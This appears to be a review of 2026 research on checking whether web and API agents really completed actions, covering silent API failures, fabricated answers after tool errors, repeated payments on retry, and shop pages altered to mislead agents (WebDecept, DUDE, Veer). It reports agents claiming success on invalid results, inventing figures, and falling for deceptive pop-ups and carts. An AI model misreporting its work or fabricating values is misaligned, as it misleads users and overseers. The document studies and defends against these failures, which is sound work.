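TaskVM may also have helped people understand what had happened, but the evidence comes from only a few responses. When asked about the state of the applications, people got every question right in 12 of 21 cases with TaskVM and in nine of 20 with the chat. They were about 70% confident on average with either interface, so they were overconfident with both.

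Yang and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their verifier. A booking screen may show a changed date, but this doesn't prove that the airline has processed the cancellation or the refund. Any method that only reads screens has the same limit, which is why Suh and colleagues' step judge located none of the failures that never became visible.

### Drafts, wrong values and damaged records

Three benchmark studies from 2026 looked behind the screen to find out what agents had really left there.

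*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 2,910 short tasks, each built around one control such as a date picker or a slider. The scoring program accepts only a committed end state. In one task, the page has three similar tables, and the agent has to filter the invoices table by "Late" and "EUR" and then click that table's Apply button. The agent fails if it chooses both filters without clicking Apply, or if it filters the orders table instead.

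Guan and colleagues classified 8,864 failed attempts by five models according to their main cause. In 11.6%, the agent had left out the final step that applies or confirms its choice. In another 19.9%, it lost an open menu, an editing mode or a selection before it could commit the change. A language model that classified one agent's failures attributed 20.0% to missing confirmations. These mistakes are common enough to justify a routine check for unsaved edits. However, the scoring program inspects the page's own state, so its results don't show whether a server would have kept the change.

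*LIVEUIBENCH* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the change did reach the server, but with the wrong value. The researchers had language models build small applications and then respond to a user's requests in them. In one run, the user asked for the priority of a record about a wetland sensor to be medium. The screen displayed a confirmation of the update and showed the priority as "Normal". In the saved record, the priority was "low", and it was still "low" after the researchers refreshed and reopened the application.

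The record was still there after the reopening, so a check for that passed. A judge looking at the screen also approved, perhaps because "Normal" is a reasonable name for a medium priority. Reloading helps to show what is saved, but a wrong value can also persist after a reload, so the agent could have caught the error only by reading the stored value and comparing it with the request.

Such disagreements were frequent. For about 10,200 interactions, Zhang and colleagues could compare what the screen showed with what the service had recorded:

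| | Service checks passed | Service checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible checks passed** | 2,903 | 1,351 |
| **Visible checks failed** | 2,305 | 3,626 |

When the screen looked right, the service checks failed 32% of the time. Commercial sites should do much better than applications that a model has just written, so this figure is a poor guide to a real ticket shop. The table shows that the opposite mismatch, where the service checks passed but the screen checks failed, was more common. In one run, a change of alarm passed the service checks, but the screen failed the check for which alarm was active. An agent that trusted such a screen might repeat an action that had already worked.

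Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, looked at what agents leave behind when they fail. Their 28 tasks use Windows programs, many of them from clinics and offices where staff still enter everything by hand. After each run, a program compared files, databases and returned values with what the task allowed. Combined with the agent's own report, this gives four outcomes:

| Agent | Reported success, result valid | Stopped or failed, no damage | Reported success, result invalid | Stopped or failed, left damage | Invalid results |
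|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 17.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 14.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

These results are for instructions written by experts, with one run per task. The last column is an upper limit on damaged records, because a wrong answer to a question about, say, a patient's number also counts as invalid, even if the agent changed nothing.

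GPT-5.4 did no damage but completed only one task. Opus 4.6 did far more useful work, but it left an invalid result in three runs and reported all three as successes. Kimi K2.5 reported success 20 times and was wrong in eight of them. Damage was rarer in runs that the agents reported as failures, with five cases across all six agents. Checking only the reported failures would therefore miss most of the invalid results.

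In one of these runs, the agent had to add a patient to a dental practice's database. It reported success and returned a plausible record, but the insurance number in the database was 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Reopening the patient's record and comparing each field with the request would probably have exposed the error, whether the agent had mistyped the number or the program had altered it.

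When a model instead wrote the instructions from a screen recording, Opus 4.6 completed 14 tasks rather than 22, but still produced three invalid results. Most of the tasks it no longer completed ended in harmless failures. If an agent can't follow its instructions and stops, the practice loses a few minutes, while a wrong insurance number may go unnoticed until somebody sends a bill.

### Which evidence to seek first

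Before relying on a result, an agent can choose among several kinds of evidence. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A message on the same page | A click that did nothing; an error that the page displays | A change that the server hasn't stored; a wrong value in the record |
| A reload after a short wait | An unsaved draft; a change that existed only in the browser; an outdated view | A request still in progress; an old copy of the page; effects shown elsewhere |
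| A separate page, such as the order history | A confirmation with no order behind it; a second order, if the page lists both | An order that the list shows late or not at all; a mistake in the data behind both pages |
| A read through another channel, such as the shop's programming interface or the user's bank | A mistake in how the website displays the record | A mistake in anything the agent didn't ask about; a later change; a decision that another company hasn't made yet |

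The ranking is a rule of thumb. For example, a separate page that shows only "1 order" is worse evidence of the travel date than a reloaded page with all the details. Each kind of evidence helps only if the agent compares it with the user's request.

Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, uses a similar ranking in software that his company develops. The software checks an agent's work at the few steps that change a record and reports the weakest kind of evidence it had to rely on. In 24 runs of administrative tasks for a clinic, reloading one browser tab cut wrong results that passed as successes from 17 to 11. But the check also stopped five correct runs because the evidence for them was on other tabs, so only five runs were both correct and approved, compared with seven before.

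A version that compared several tabs approved 11 correct runs and 10 wrong ones. Even without checks, the agents in that comparison did better, so not all of the improvement comes from the extra tabs. Still, reloading only the agent's current page is a poor test when a task has effects in several places. For example, a ticket purchase should leave a booking in the account and a single charge on the card, which appear on different pages.

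Checking the saved record through another channel also has limits. The software in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) changes an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers track their work, and then requests the issue again to check its title, text, status, labels and assigned people. A match shows that those fields now hold the right values. It doesn't show that the request had no other effects, or even that it caused the change, since a colleague might have made the same edit. Similarly, a charge on a bank statement shows that the shop took the money but not that it issued the right ticket. For a refund, though, the bank is a better source than a message saying the refund was made, because the user wants the money back.

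Often the agent needs only to read what is already on the page. In the first version of his paper, Abrich reported that agents that were restarted after a crash entered a record a second time in 21 of 32 runs. Those agents had seen the page's buttons and links but not its text. When he repeated the test with the text included, none of 32 runs produced a duplicate, because the agents found the saved record in the list and moved on to the next record.

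Abrich names three cases in which no screen would have helped: the server stores the record after the agent has looked, another worker is handling the same job, or the record never appears in any list or search. For these, he recommends that the harness write down each action before taking it and later look up the record by its identifier. If a ticket-buying agent crashed after pressing Pay, its replacement would find a note that a payment was under way. It could then look for the booking and, if it found none, ask the user or the shop before paying again.

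## SilentGuard: when a failed request looks successful

When a service on a shop's server sends a misleading response, the page that displays it is misleading too. Programs can also call such services directly through an application programming interface (API), without a browser. Most research on misleading responses tests agents that call services this way.

A service can mislead an agent in three ways:

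- **The response looks valid but doesn't answer the request.** A search for trains on 18 December returns today's trains.
- **The action ran but was the wrong one.** The service cancels a ticket that the fare rules don't allow anyone to cancel, and returns no error.
- **The action ran but the agent sees a failure.** The shop charges the card, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees a timeout.

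All the results below come from agents or programs that called services directly, except those for WAREX, which injects faults between a browser and a website.

### Requests that a service partly ignores

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) presents SilentGuard, a harness that tests the responses an agent receives. The paper also measures how 15 public research services, such as gene and chemistry databases, respond to plausible mistakes. When a request gave a filter a slightly wrong name, ten of the services ignored the filter and returned the unfiltered count with the status code for success. In the worst case, the chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. Three services ignored a typing error in a filter's value, and six of 14 returned fewer records than requested without reporting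 an error. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults. The requests contained deliberate mistakes, so these results don't show how often ordinary requests fail.

Commercial services have the same problem. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent altered requests to live services from 27 vendors. On one of them, a search for the job level "vp" at companies of a certain size found 28,417 people, but the same search with "vice_president" found none. Writing the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200" returned 160,884 people, the same number as leaving the size out.

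When the vendor had published its rules in a form a program could check, all 111 bad requests produced an error, but when the rules appeared only in a sentence of the documentation, 44 of 61 failed silently. However, 110 of the 111 errors came from Monid, an intermediary that checks requests before passing them on, so the result shows the value of such checks more than how the vendors' own servers behave. The researchers disclose ties to Monid as a competing interest.

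Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on these services. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the models tried another value 11 times and never found one that worked. In 41% of the runs they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. For one filter, whose description gave a single example of an accepted value, the models failed silently in all 88 attempts. When the researchers put the accepted values in a machine-readable list, silent failures fell to 0 of 89. A drop-down menu on a website helps an agent in much the same way, but an agent that types into a free text box or writes a search URL itself doesn't get this help.

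### How SilentGuard tests a response

Suppose a catalogue contains 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. An agent asks how many tumour samples passed, but the service ignores the second condition and returns 120. Nothing in the response reveals the mistake, so the harness sends two more queries and tests whether

*N*(tumour and passed) + *N*(tumour and not passed) = *N*(tumour)

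where *N* is the count the service returns. With a correct service, 90 + 30 = 120. The faulty one returns 120 for all three queries, and 120 + 120 is not 120. The harness repeats the test for each condition in the request, because the service could have ignored any of them.

SilentGuard has other exact checks. If a service publishes the names of its filters, the harness stops any request that uses a different name. For a list, it checks that every record meets the conditions and that none appears twice. It can also change a filter's value and see whether the count changes. This last check caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the real services ignored.

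Where no exact check exists, the harness learns patterns from good responses, for example that a price is always positive. A learned pattern can be wrong, so the harness treats it more cautiously:

1. If a response passes every check, the agent receives it unchanged.
2. If it fails, the harness sends the same request again and uses the new response if that passes.
3. If the new response fails an exact check, the harness removes the suspect figure and tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined.
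4. If it fails only a learned check, the agent receives the data with a warning.

The harness also checks the agent's final answer. If the agent gives a count that didn't pass, the harness rejects it up to twice and then answers that the count cannot be determined.

### Why a warning was not enough

Dip and colleagues tested seven open models on questions about a catalogue of 400 records. The catalogue's service returned wrong counts in six different ways, and repeating a request didn't help. The results were:

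| Treatment of a suspect count | Wrong answers, faulty service | Correct answers, faulty service | Correct answers, working service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| No check, but the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 73.3% | 16.4% | 86.1% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

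Agents often reported a count even when they had evidence against it. In one version, a judge saw the results of the extra queries and passed its verdict to the agent. The agent still reported the suspect figure in 77.4% of the runs the judge flagged. When an earlier version of the check warned the agent, it did so in 64.4% of the warned runs. The warnings did have some effect, as the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Models also often carried on despite WebFovea's notes about unchanged pages.

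Judging by the table, an agent seems to need both evidence of a fault and permission not to give a number. Permission alone changed almost nothing. Combining it with a warning helped greatly, but the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. The effect of a warning also varied among three newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers in faulty runs fell from 89.4% to 11.3%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. SilentGuard reduced the rate to 1.4% or less for all three.

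SilentGuard achieves this mostly by withholding answers. Some of the counts it withheld were correct, because a fault doesn't always change the result. It does less well on unfamiliar faults. On six types that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. When the researchers made a service give wrong counts that always added up, the check caught only 2.8% of them, because comparing a service's answers with each other can't reveal an error that is consistent across all of them.

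Agents could often recover from a failed request on real services. Dip and colleagues gave the agents documentation for nine services with one filter name wrong. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Its check of filter names did as well alone, because the error message listed the accepted names and the agent could fix the request. In a smaller test, the documentation gave the wrong date format for a valid filter. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 97.1% to 20.0%, but the rate of correct answers was only 2.9%. An error message that tells the agent what to change is therefore more useful than just withholding the figure.

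A web agent could use the check that changes a filter's value. If it changes the date of a train search from 18 to 19 December and the list of trains stays the same, the site may have ignored the date. The timetable could also be the same on both days, so the agent should check the date shown with the results. Such tests are safe for searches but not for actions that change something.

### Open failures and partial data

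Agents are much more honest about a failure when the tool reports it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance and had a simulated tool return something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value the tool hadn't supplied, or blamed a policy or limit that didn't exist. None of the 172 responses was dishonest when the tool's status was "error", compared with 45.3% of responses when the status was "ok" but the value was blacked out.

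Across all failure types, 14.10% of responses were dishonest. That fell to 0.87% when Sethi and colleagues required the model to label the tool's result "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. The label gives the model an acceptable alternative to supplying a value, much as permission to answer "cannot be determined" does. But every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would label a good result "FAILED".

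Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar pattern with real files, databases and a local web server. When the system denied access, four agents reported failure or gave no result in 78.1% of runs, and fabricated an answer in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs. In one such run, the agent added up only half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

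In the study by Sethi and colleagues, by contrast, cut-off responses led to dishonest answers only 3.5% of the time. The missing data was probably easier to notice there, because the tool's response stopped before the requested value, while a shortened table of sales can look complete. The first page of a list of trains can also look complete, even though the cheapest fare the user wants may be on a later page.

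Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared the agent's answer with what the tools had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% on partial data. The monitor started only after a visible error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. A total calculated correctly from incomplete rows would also pass most of the monitor's checks. Telling the agent never to invent values didn't help on partial data, since the agent had no indication that anything was missing.

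### Actions that break the rules without an error

A service can also carry out a request it should have refused. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this in a simulated airline, where an agent serves customers and changes their bookings. The airline's tools carry out any request in the right format. The rules about refunds and changes exist only in a document that the agent has to follow. If the agent cancels a ticket against the rules, the tool correctly reports the cancellation but doesn't indicate that it wasn't allowed.

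With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool raising an error. The figure includes every wrong final state, whether or not a forbidden action caused it. Without an error, an operator can't tell which runs to repeat.

Reddy and colleagues added four fixed rules to the harness. Before a tool changes anything, a short program reads the proposed action and the current booking. If the action breaks a rule, the harness blocks it and tells the agent why, and the agent can try something else. To audit the rules, the researchers compared each blocked action with a reference solution and counted the block as correct if that solution also avoided the action:

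| Rule | Actions blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a booking only if its fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken allow it | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 78% |
| Charge correctly for bags and don't remove any | 42 | 5% |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

With the rules, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and by almost the same amount in another 750. The share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation rule with most of the gain, although success fell by only two points when they removed it. The explanations may have helped too, since the agent could use them to choose a permitted action.

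The cancellation rule was most useful when a customer gave false information. In one task, the customer's description of the booking would have allowed a cancellation. The rule checked the database instead, and the agent succeeded in all 16 attempts with the rule and at most one without it. But the baggage rule was nearly always wrong, so even a fixed rule needs testing before it can block actions. Blocking an action also doesn't ensure that the agent finds a way to continue. In one task, the same rule kept blocking the agent, which failed every time.

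In a simulated shop, the tools already refused forbidden actions, and extra rules brought no benefit. Such rules are therefore best built into the service itself where possible. A customer's agent can apply them only to what it can see, such as the order summary.

### Paying again after a timeout

Suppose the agent pays £60 for Ruth Hall's ticket and the shop's reply gets lost. The postcondition is that exactly one booking exists for Ruth Hall on the chosen train on 18 December. An agent that retries immediately breaks that condition, while one that checks first finds that it already holds:

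| Time after the click | Agent that retries at once | Agent that checks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Presses Pay | Presses Pay |
| 2 seconds | The shop charges £60 and stores the booking, but its reply gets lost | The same |
| 30 seconds | Sees a timeout and presses Pay again | Sees a timeout and opens the booking list |
| 35 seconds | Has bought two tickets for £120 | Finds one matching booking and stops |

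*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* calls this method verify-before-retry. If the check finds that the action worked, the harness reports success. If it finds that the action definitely didn't happen, the harness sends it again. If the check is inconclusive, the harness waits and checks again. If the result is still unclear after a limited number of rounds, it returns "failure". For a payment, that report could be false, because the charge may have gone through. The agent should instead tell the user that the outcome is unknown.

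The method also gives each action an idempotency key, a code that stays the same when the harness repeats a request. A server that supports such keys detects the repeat and doesn't act twice. A web agent usually can't set the key when it clicks a button, so it depends on the shop to prevent repeated actions.

The paper tested the method in a simulation with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and 25 runs per setting. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. At the highest rate of faults, an agent that simply retried repeated an action in 72% of runs, compared with 20% for one that checked first. Checking first also raised the success rate from 64% to 100%. In a second task, which was to record an invoice, the agent that simply retried succeeded in 96% of runs but repeated an action in 76%. A benchmark that scored only the final result would have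 missed nearly all of these repeats.

In a separate test, checking without ever retrying did about as well as the full method, which lets the harness retry after a check. Checking alone completed about 80% of tasks and repeated actions in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for the full method. This is another reason to ask the user before paying again.

Idempotency keys don't replace the check. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded model requests and dropped or delayed the response after the action had run. Simple harnesses repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34, the service refused the second attempt because it allowed the change only from a particular earlier state. A harness with action records, keys and a check of the service afterwards never repeated an action. With only the check switched off, it still never repeated an action, but it couldn't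 determine in any trial whether the action had happened. At a ticket shop, a key would prevent a second charge, but Ruth Hall still wouldn't know whether she had a ticket.

Retrying without a check can raise a benchmark score but also repeat actions that had already succeeded. Dip and colleagues tried sending every request twice in a set of multi-step tasks. When the fault disappeared after one request, this completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. It also repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

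### WAREX: faults between the browser and the site

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, tested how web agents cope when a site fails openly. WAREX is a proxy, a program that all traffic between the browser and the site passes through. It can delay or replace a response without changing the site or the agent. In the main experiments, it injected three kinds of fault:

- For a network error, it waited ten seconds and then showed an error page.
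- For a server error, it returned status code 500.
- For a JavaScript fault, it delayed the page's scripts by ten seconds, so that some buttons or images appeared broken or missing.

Kara and colleagues used 660 tasks from WebArena, 112 from REAL, which has copies of popular sites, and 643 from WebVoyager, which uses live sites. GPT-4o controlled all the agents. In some runs, the prompt also instructed the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error. The success rates were:

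| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, with refresh instruction | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, with refresh instruction | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agent often gave up early. With a network error, it took about three steps per task instead of 13. This fits the finding that agents are mostly honest about open failures, but a person would have refreshed the page and continued. WebVoyager's agent coped better with server errors, probably because its harness sends it to Google when a page fails.

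The refresh instruction helped on WebArena, but on REAL the results differed by only one or two tasks. Its effect on WebVoyager is uncertain because the detailed results show a gain of 11 points after server errors, while the paper's text gives only 0.25%.

The JavaScript fault reduced success on WebArena and REAL but not on WebVoyager, where the live sites load many more scripts and the proxy delayed only a few of them. The fault is harder to notice than an error page because the rest of the page looks normal. GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times in the REAL tasks with this fault, while a smaller text-only model reloaded them 15 times.

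These agents had low success rates even without faults, and newer ones may recover better. Kara and colleagues also didn't count repeated actions, so their results don't show how often an agent would pay twice after an error page. The refresh instruction is harmless after a failed search, but it could make double payments more likely because refreshing the page that follows a payment can make the browser submit the payment form again. After an error at that point, the agent should open the booking list as a separate page and not refresh the failed one.

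## WebDecept: shopping pages altered to mislead the agent

A shop can also mislead an agent on purpose. SilentGuard looks for accidental faults, which often leave a trace, such as counts that don't add up. But the author of a dishonest page can write the exact message that a check looks for. If the harness waits for "Booking confirmed", the page can show those words, and so can the order list that the agent opens next. More checks of the same site then add little, just as a second judge adds nothing if it always makes the same mistakes as the first.

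Most deception in online shops is milder than a forged confirmation. Designers use the term "dark patterns" for pages that steer people towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make, for example with a pre-ticked box. In 2023 the European Commission found manipulative practices in 148 of the 399 online shops it screened.

### A test shop with seven deceptions

For *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) built WebDecept, which alters the pages of a test shop from VisualWebArena while an agent is using it. WebDecept changes the pages in the browser and leaves the shop's server unchanged, so they can repeat every test under the same conditions.

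The agent has 45 tasks, such as buying the highest-rated earphones on a page, and must get through checkout within 15 steps. Each task starts on an honest page. At a set point, WebDecept introduces one of seven deceptions:

- Four are misleading messages. They appear in a pop-up or a banner, with either a fixed text or one that a language model wrote for the user's task.
- One changes where the agent's next link leads. The screenshot doesn't show this, but the accessibility tree does.
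- One puts a donation in the cart, worth 20% of the product's price, without any action by the agent.
- One raises the total to 120% of the original price.

Five models tried every combination under two prompts. The first only warned that websites may not be trustworthy. The second gave explicit rules, such as verifying before checkout that the cart held only what the user had requested and that the total added up.

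The table shows how often each model then did something unsafe, such as clicking the misleading message or going on to checkout with the donation. It includes only runs that reached the deception. The first figure is for the mild warning and the second is for the rules.

| Deception | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up, fixed text | 53% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 62% / 41% | 58% / 21% | 100% / 34% |
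| Pop-up, written for the task | 83% / 6% | 2% / 0% | 100% / 89% | 84% / 26% | 100% / 49% |
| Banner, fixed text | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Banner, written for the task | 34% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 47% / 4% | 21% / 0% |
| Redirected link | 100% / 84% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Donation in the cart | 100% / 14% | 100% / 11% | 100% / 27% | 100% / 19% | 100% / 26% |
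| Raised total | 100% / 88% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 90% | 100% / 75% | 100% / 83% |

GPT-5.1 almost never fell for a message, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet usually clicked pop-ups written for its task, even when given the rules. The redirected link and the raised total misled every model most of the time under either prompt. The cart and total figures for Gemini and Qwen come from few runs, because those agents seldom reached checkout.

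A benchmark that counts only completed purchases would miss the last two deceptions, because an agent that overpays still buys the product. GPT-5.1 had the highest completion rate in this comparison, 59% on tasks with a raised total, but it never detected the higher price.

### An item the agent never added

The altered cart shows the donation openly. An agent that reads the page correctly will see it, but the page can't tell the agent whether the donation belongs there. The agent's earlier actions can. Suppose the cart for Ruth Hall's train ticket contains the ticket for £60 and a donation of £12. The harness could make this check before paying:

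1. It lists what its record of executed actions should have put in the cart, which is one ticket.
2. It reads the items and quantities that the cart shows.
3. It looks for items that no action explains, and finds the donation.
4. It compares the donation with the user's request. Since the user didn't ask for it, the harness removes it and repeats the check, or asks the user.

The shop can't alter this record, because the harness wrote each entry when it carried out the action.

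The models in WebDecept already had a short record of this kind, because their prompt always listed their last ten actions, which would cover most of a 15-step task. Yet with only the mild warning, all five went on to checkout with the donation in every run that reached the cart. The rules cut this to between 11% and 27%, so the models could often spot the extra item once they were told to look for it. A fixed comparison in the harness wouldn't rely on the model to check, but Shi and colleagues didn't test one.

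The rules also made some agents give up. On the altered-cart tasks, GPT-5.1's completion rate fell from 53% to 9% and Claude's from 49% to 29%, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 42% to 46%. GPT-4o went on with the donation in at most 14% of runs, so it must have bought the product without the donation in most of the tasks it completed, which is clearly the best result for the user.

An unexplained item doesn't prove that a shop is dishonest, because honest shops also add booking fees and free gifts, and many keep items from an earlier visit. The agent also can't work out from the action record what the order should cost. GPT-5.1 accepted the 20% increase in every run, even with a rule to check the sum. This was true whether it received the page as a plain image, an image with labelled elements or an image with the accessibility tree. It noticed the increase more often when the total was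 1.5 or 2 times the original.

The harness should add up the prices with a few lines of code. But if a shop raised the item prices along with the total, the sum would still be correct, as with the consistent wrong counts that got past SilentGuard. The harness should also compare the total with the price it recorded when the agent chose the product, and with any limit the user set.

### "Don't Click That": learning from past mistakes

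*Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUDE, a defence meant to give agents the kind of experience that teaches people to distrust certain buttons. A second model, the evaluator, receives the screenshot, the task and the position of each proposed click. It labels the click as right for the task, useless or deceptive, and gives its confidence. The harness carries out the click only if it is labelled right for the task. Otherwise, the agent has to try something else.

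The evaluator learns in two stages. In the first, it labels clicks on pages where people have marked the correct and the deceptive areas, and receives a reward *R*:

*R* = *γ* if the label is right, and *R* = −*αωγ* if it is wrong

Here *γ* is the evaluator's confidence, and *α* adjusts the penalty for how ambiguous the case is. The weight *ω* is 10 if the evaluator approves a deceptive click and 1 if it rejects a good one. Without this weighting, the rate at which the evaluator approved deceptive clicks rose from 9.75% to 27.53%.

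The second stage turns the remaining mistakes into written advice. Another model reads a batch of failures along with the current advice and rewrites the advice to cover them. The evaluator then retries those cases, along with some it had already solved, to check that the new advice hasn't broken anything. Mistakes that keep recurring get priority in later batches. One piece of advice is never to assume that a pre-ticked box favours the user.

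Zhang and colleagues tested DUDE on 200 tasks. UI-TARS was the only one of their three main agents that deceptive elements often misled:

| Evaluator for UI-TARS | Tasks completed | Tasks that failed through deception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 23.5% |
| Small (two billion parameters) | 35.5% | 0% |
| Larger (seven billion parameters) | 58.0% | 1.5% |

These reductions are much larger than the 53.8% in the paper's abstract, which doesn't follow from the detailed results. The larger evaluator also helped with failures that had little to do with deception. It raised the share of tasks completed by an agent built on GLM-4.6V-Flash from 9.5% to 60.5%, although deception had caused only 4% of the agent's runs to fail without it. In most of the other failed runs, the agent had clicked on an irrelevant part of the page. The evaluator prompted it to retry after such clicks.

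The small evaluator prevented every deception, but UI-TARS completed 16 fewer tasks with it, probably because the evaluator also rejected good clicks. The benchmark includes 910 ordinary pages, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often DUDE rejected a correct click on them. Some needless rejections are likely, since the reward penalizes a wrong approval ten times as heavily as a wrong rejection.

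DUDE also isn't designed to catch an altered cart. Its tests used still screenshots, and the evaluator doesn't receive a record of earlier actions. Clicking "Checkout" is the correct action for a purchase, whether or not the cart contains a donation.

### Removing the item and carrying on

*Before Acting, Change the State* repeated WebDecept with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and several defences. The paper's own defence, Veer, derives the user's permissions from the original request and keeps them fixed. Veer can use a page to identify which laptop the user meant, but the page can't add permission for a warranty.

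Before each action, Veer predicts what the action would commit the user to, using the current page and a record of earlier steps. If that includes something the user didn't authorize, Veer plans how to remove it, checks the page after each correction and then lets the agent continue. The results for some of the defences were:

| Defence | Misled by the donation | Misled by the raised total | Completed safely, all seven deceptions |
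|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 of 45 | 39 of 45 | 28.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 10 of 45 | 35 of 45 | 31.7% |
| DUDE, second stage only | 37 of 45 | 38 of 45 | 31.4% |
| VIGIL, which checks actions and can reject them | 5 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 5.4% |
| Veer | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41.0% |

These counts include runs that may never have reached the cart, so the newer model may not be more careful than the older ones. The DUDE result covers only the system's written advice, without its trained evaluator.

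VIGIL avoided most deceptions but completed hardly any tasks. On another benchmark, TrickyArena, Veer safely completed 75 of 88 tasks, but only 44 when it could block actions and not correct the page. These results suggest that correcting the page works better than only blocking actions. Without its record of earlier steps, Veer safely completed 68.

Veer's overall safe completion rate of 41.0% understates what it can do, because WebDecept defines no safe way to finish a task after a redirected link or a raised total. On the other five deceptions, Veer safely completed 57.3% of tasks, compared with 40.0% without a defence.

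However, Veer depends on what the page shows. It can't detect an extra that exists only on the shop's server. It also confirms its corrections on the shop's own page, so a shop that removed the donation from the screen but still charged for it would pass the check.

### When the page changes after the check

A page can change between the check and the click, for example when a late-loading banner moves a button, so the harness should check again immediately before acting. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a harness that monitors the page while the model is thinking and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed.

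An agent went wrong in all 14 test cases without this check, and in none with it over ten runs of each case. Warning the agent in its prompt made no difference.

The check adds less than 0.05 seconds per step but leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it raises needless alarms on legitimate pages with rotating advertisements, though they don't measure how often. Before a payment, the harness could limit these alarms by comparing only the items, the total and the button's label.

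### Evidence the page's author doesn't control

Four kinds of evidence keep their value when the page is dishonest:

| Evidence | What it can expose | What it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's record of its actions | An item or option that the agent never chose | A raised price; an extra that the page doesn't show |
| The site's address, as the browser reports it | A link that leads away from the shop the user named | Dishonesty by that shop |
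| The user's stated limits | A wrong date; an unrequested item; a total above the maximum | An overcharge within the limit |
| A record that someone else keeps, such as the user's bank | The amount charged; a second charge | A worthless ticket sold at the agreed price |

A rule restricting which web addresses an agent may open could have stopped the redirected links that misled nearly every agent in WebDecept, as long as those links led to another site. Google limits the agent in its Chrome browser to sites relevant to the task. A list of allowed sites needs some care, because an honest shop may send its customers to a payment company's site.

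Google also has a separate model check the agent's actions. According to Google Cloud, this model reads only a description of the proposed action and compares it with the user's goal. Untrusted text on the page therefore can't influence it directly. But if the description is only "press Pay" and omits the contents of the cart, the model can't detect the donation.

The user's limits are most useful if the agent can't reinterpret them. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, requires the user to sign the checkout and payment details on a trusted screen, and requires ordinary code, not a language model, to validate them. The user can also sign conditions in advance for purchases that the agent makes alone. If the user signed for one ticket at £60 and the shop then added a donation, the order would no longer match what they had signed. But if the donation was already in the cart, the user would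 have to notice it before signing.

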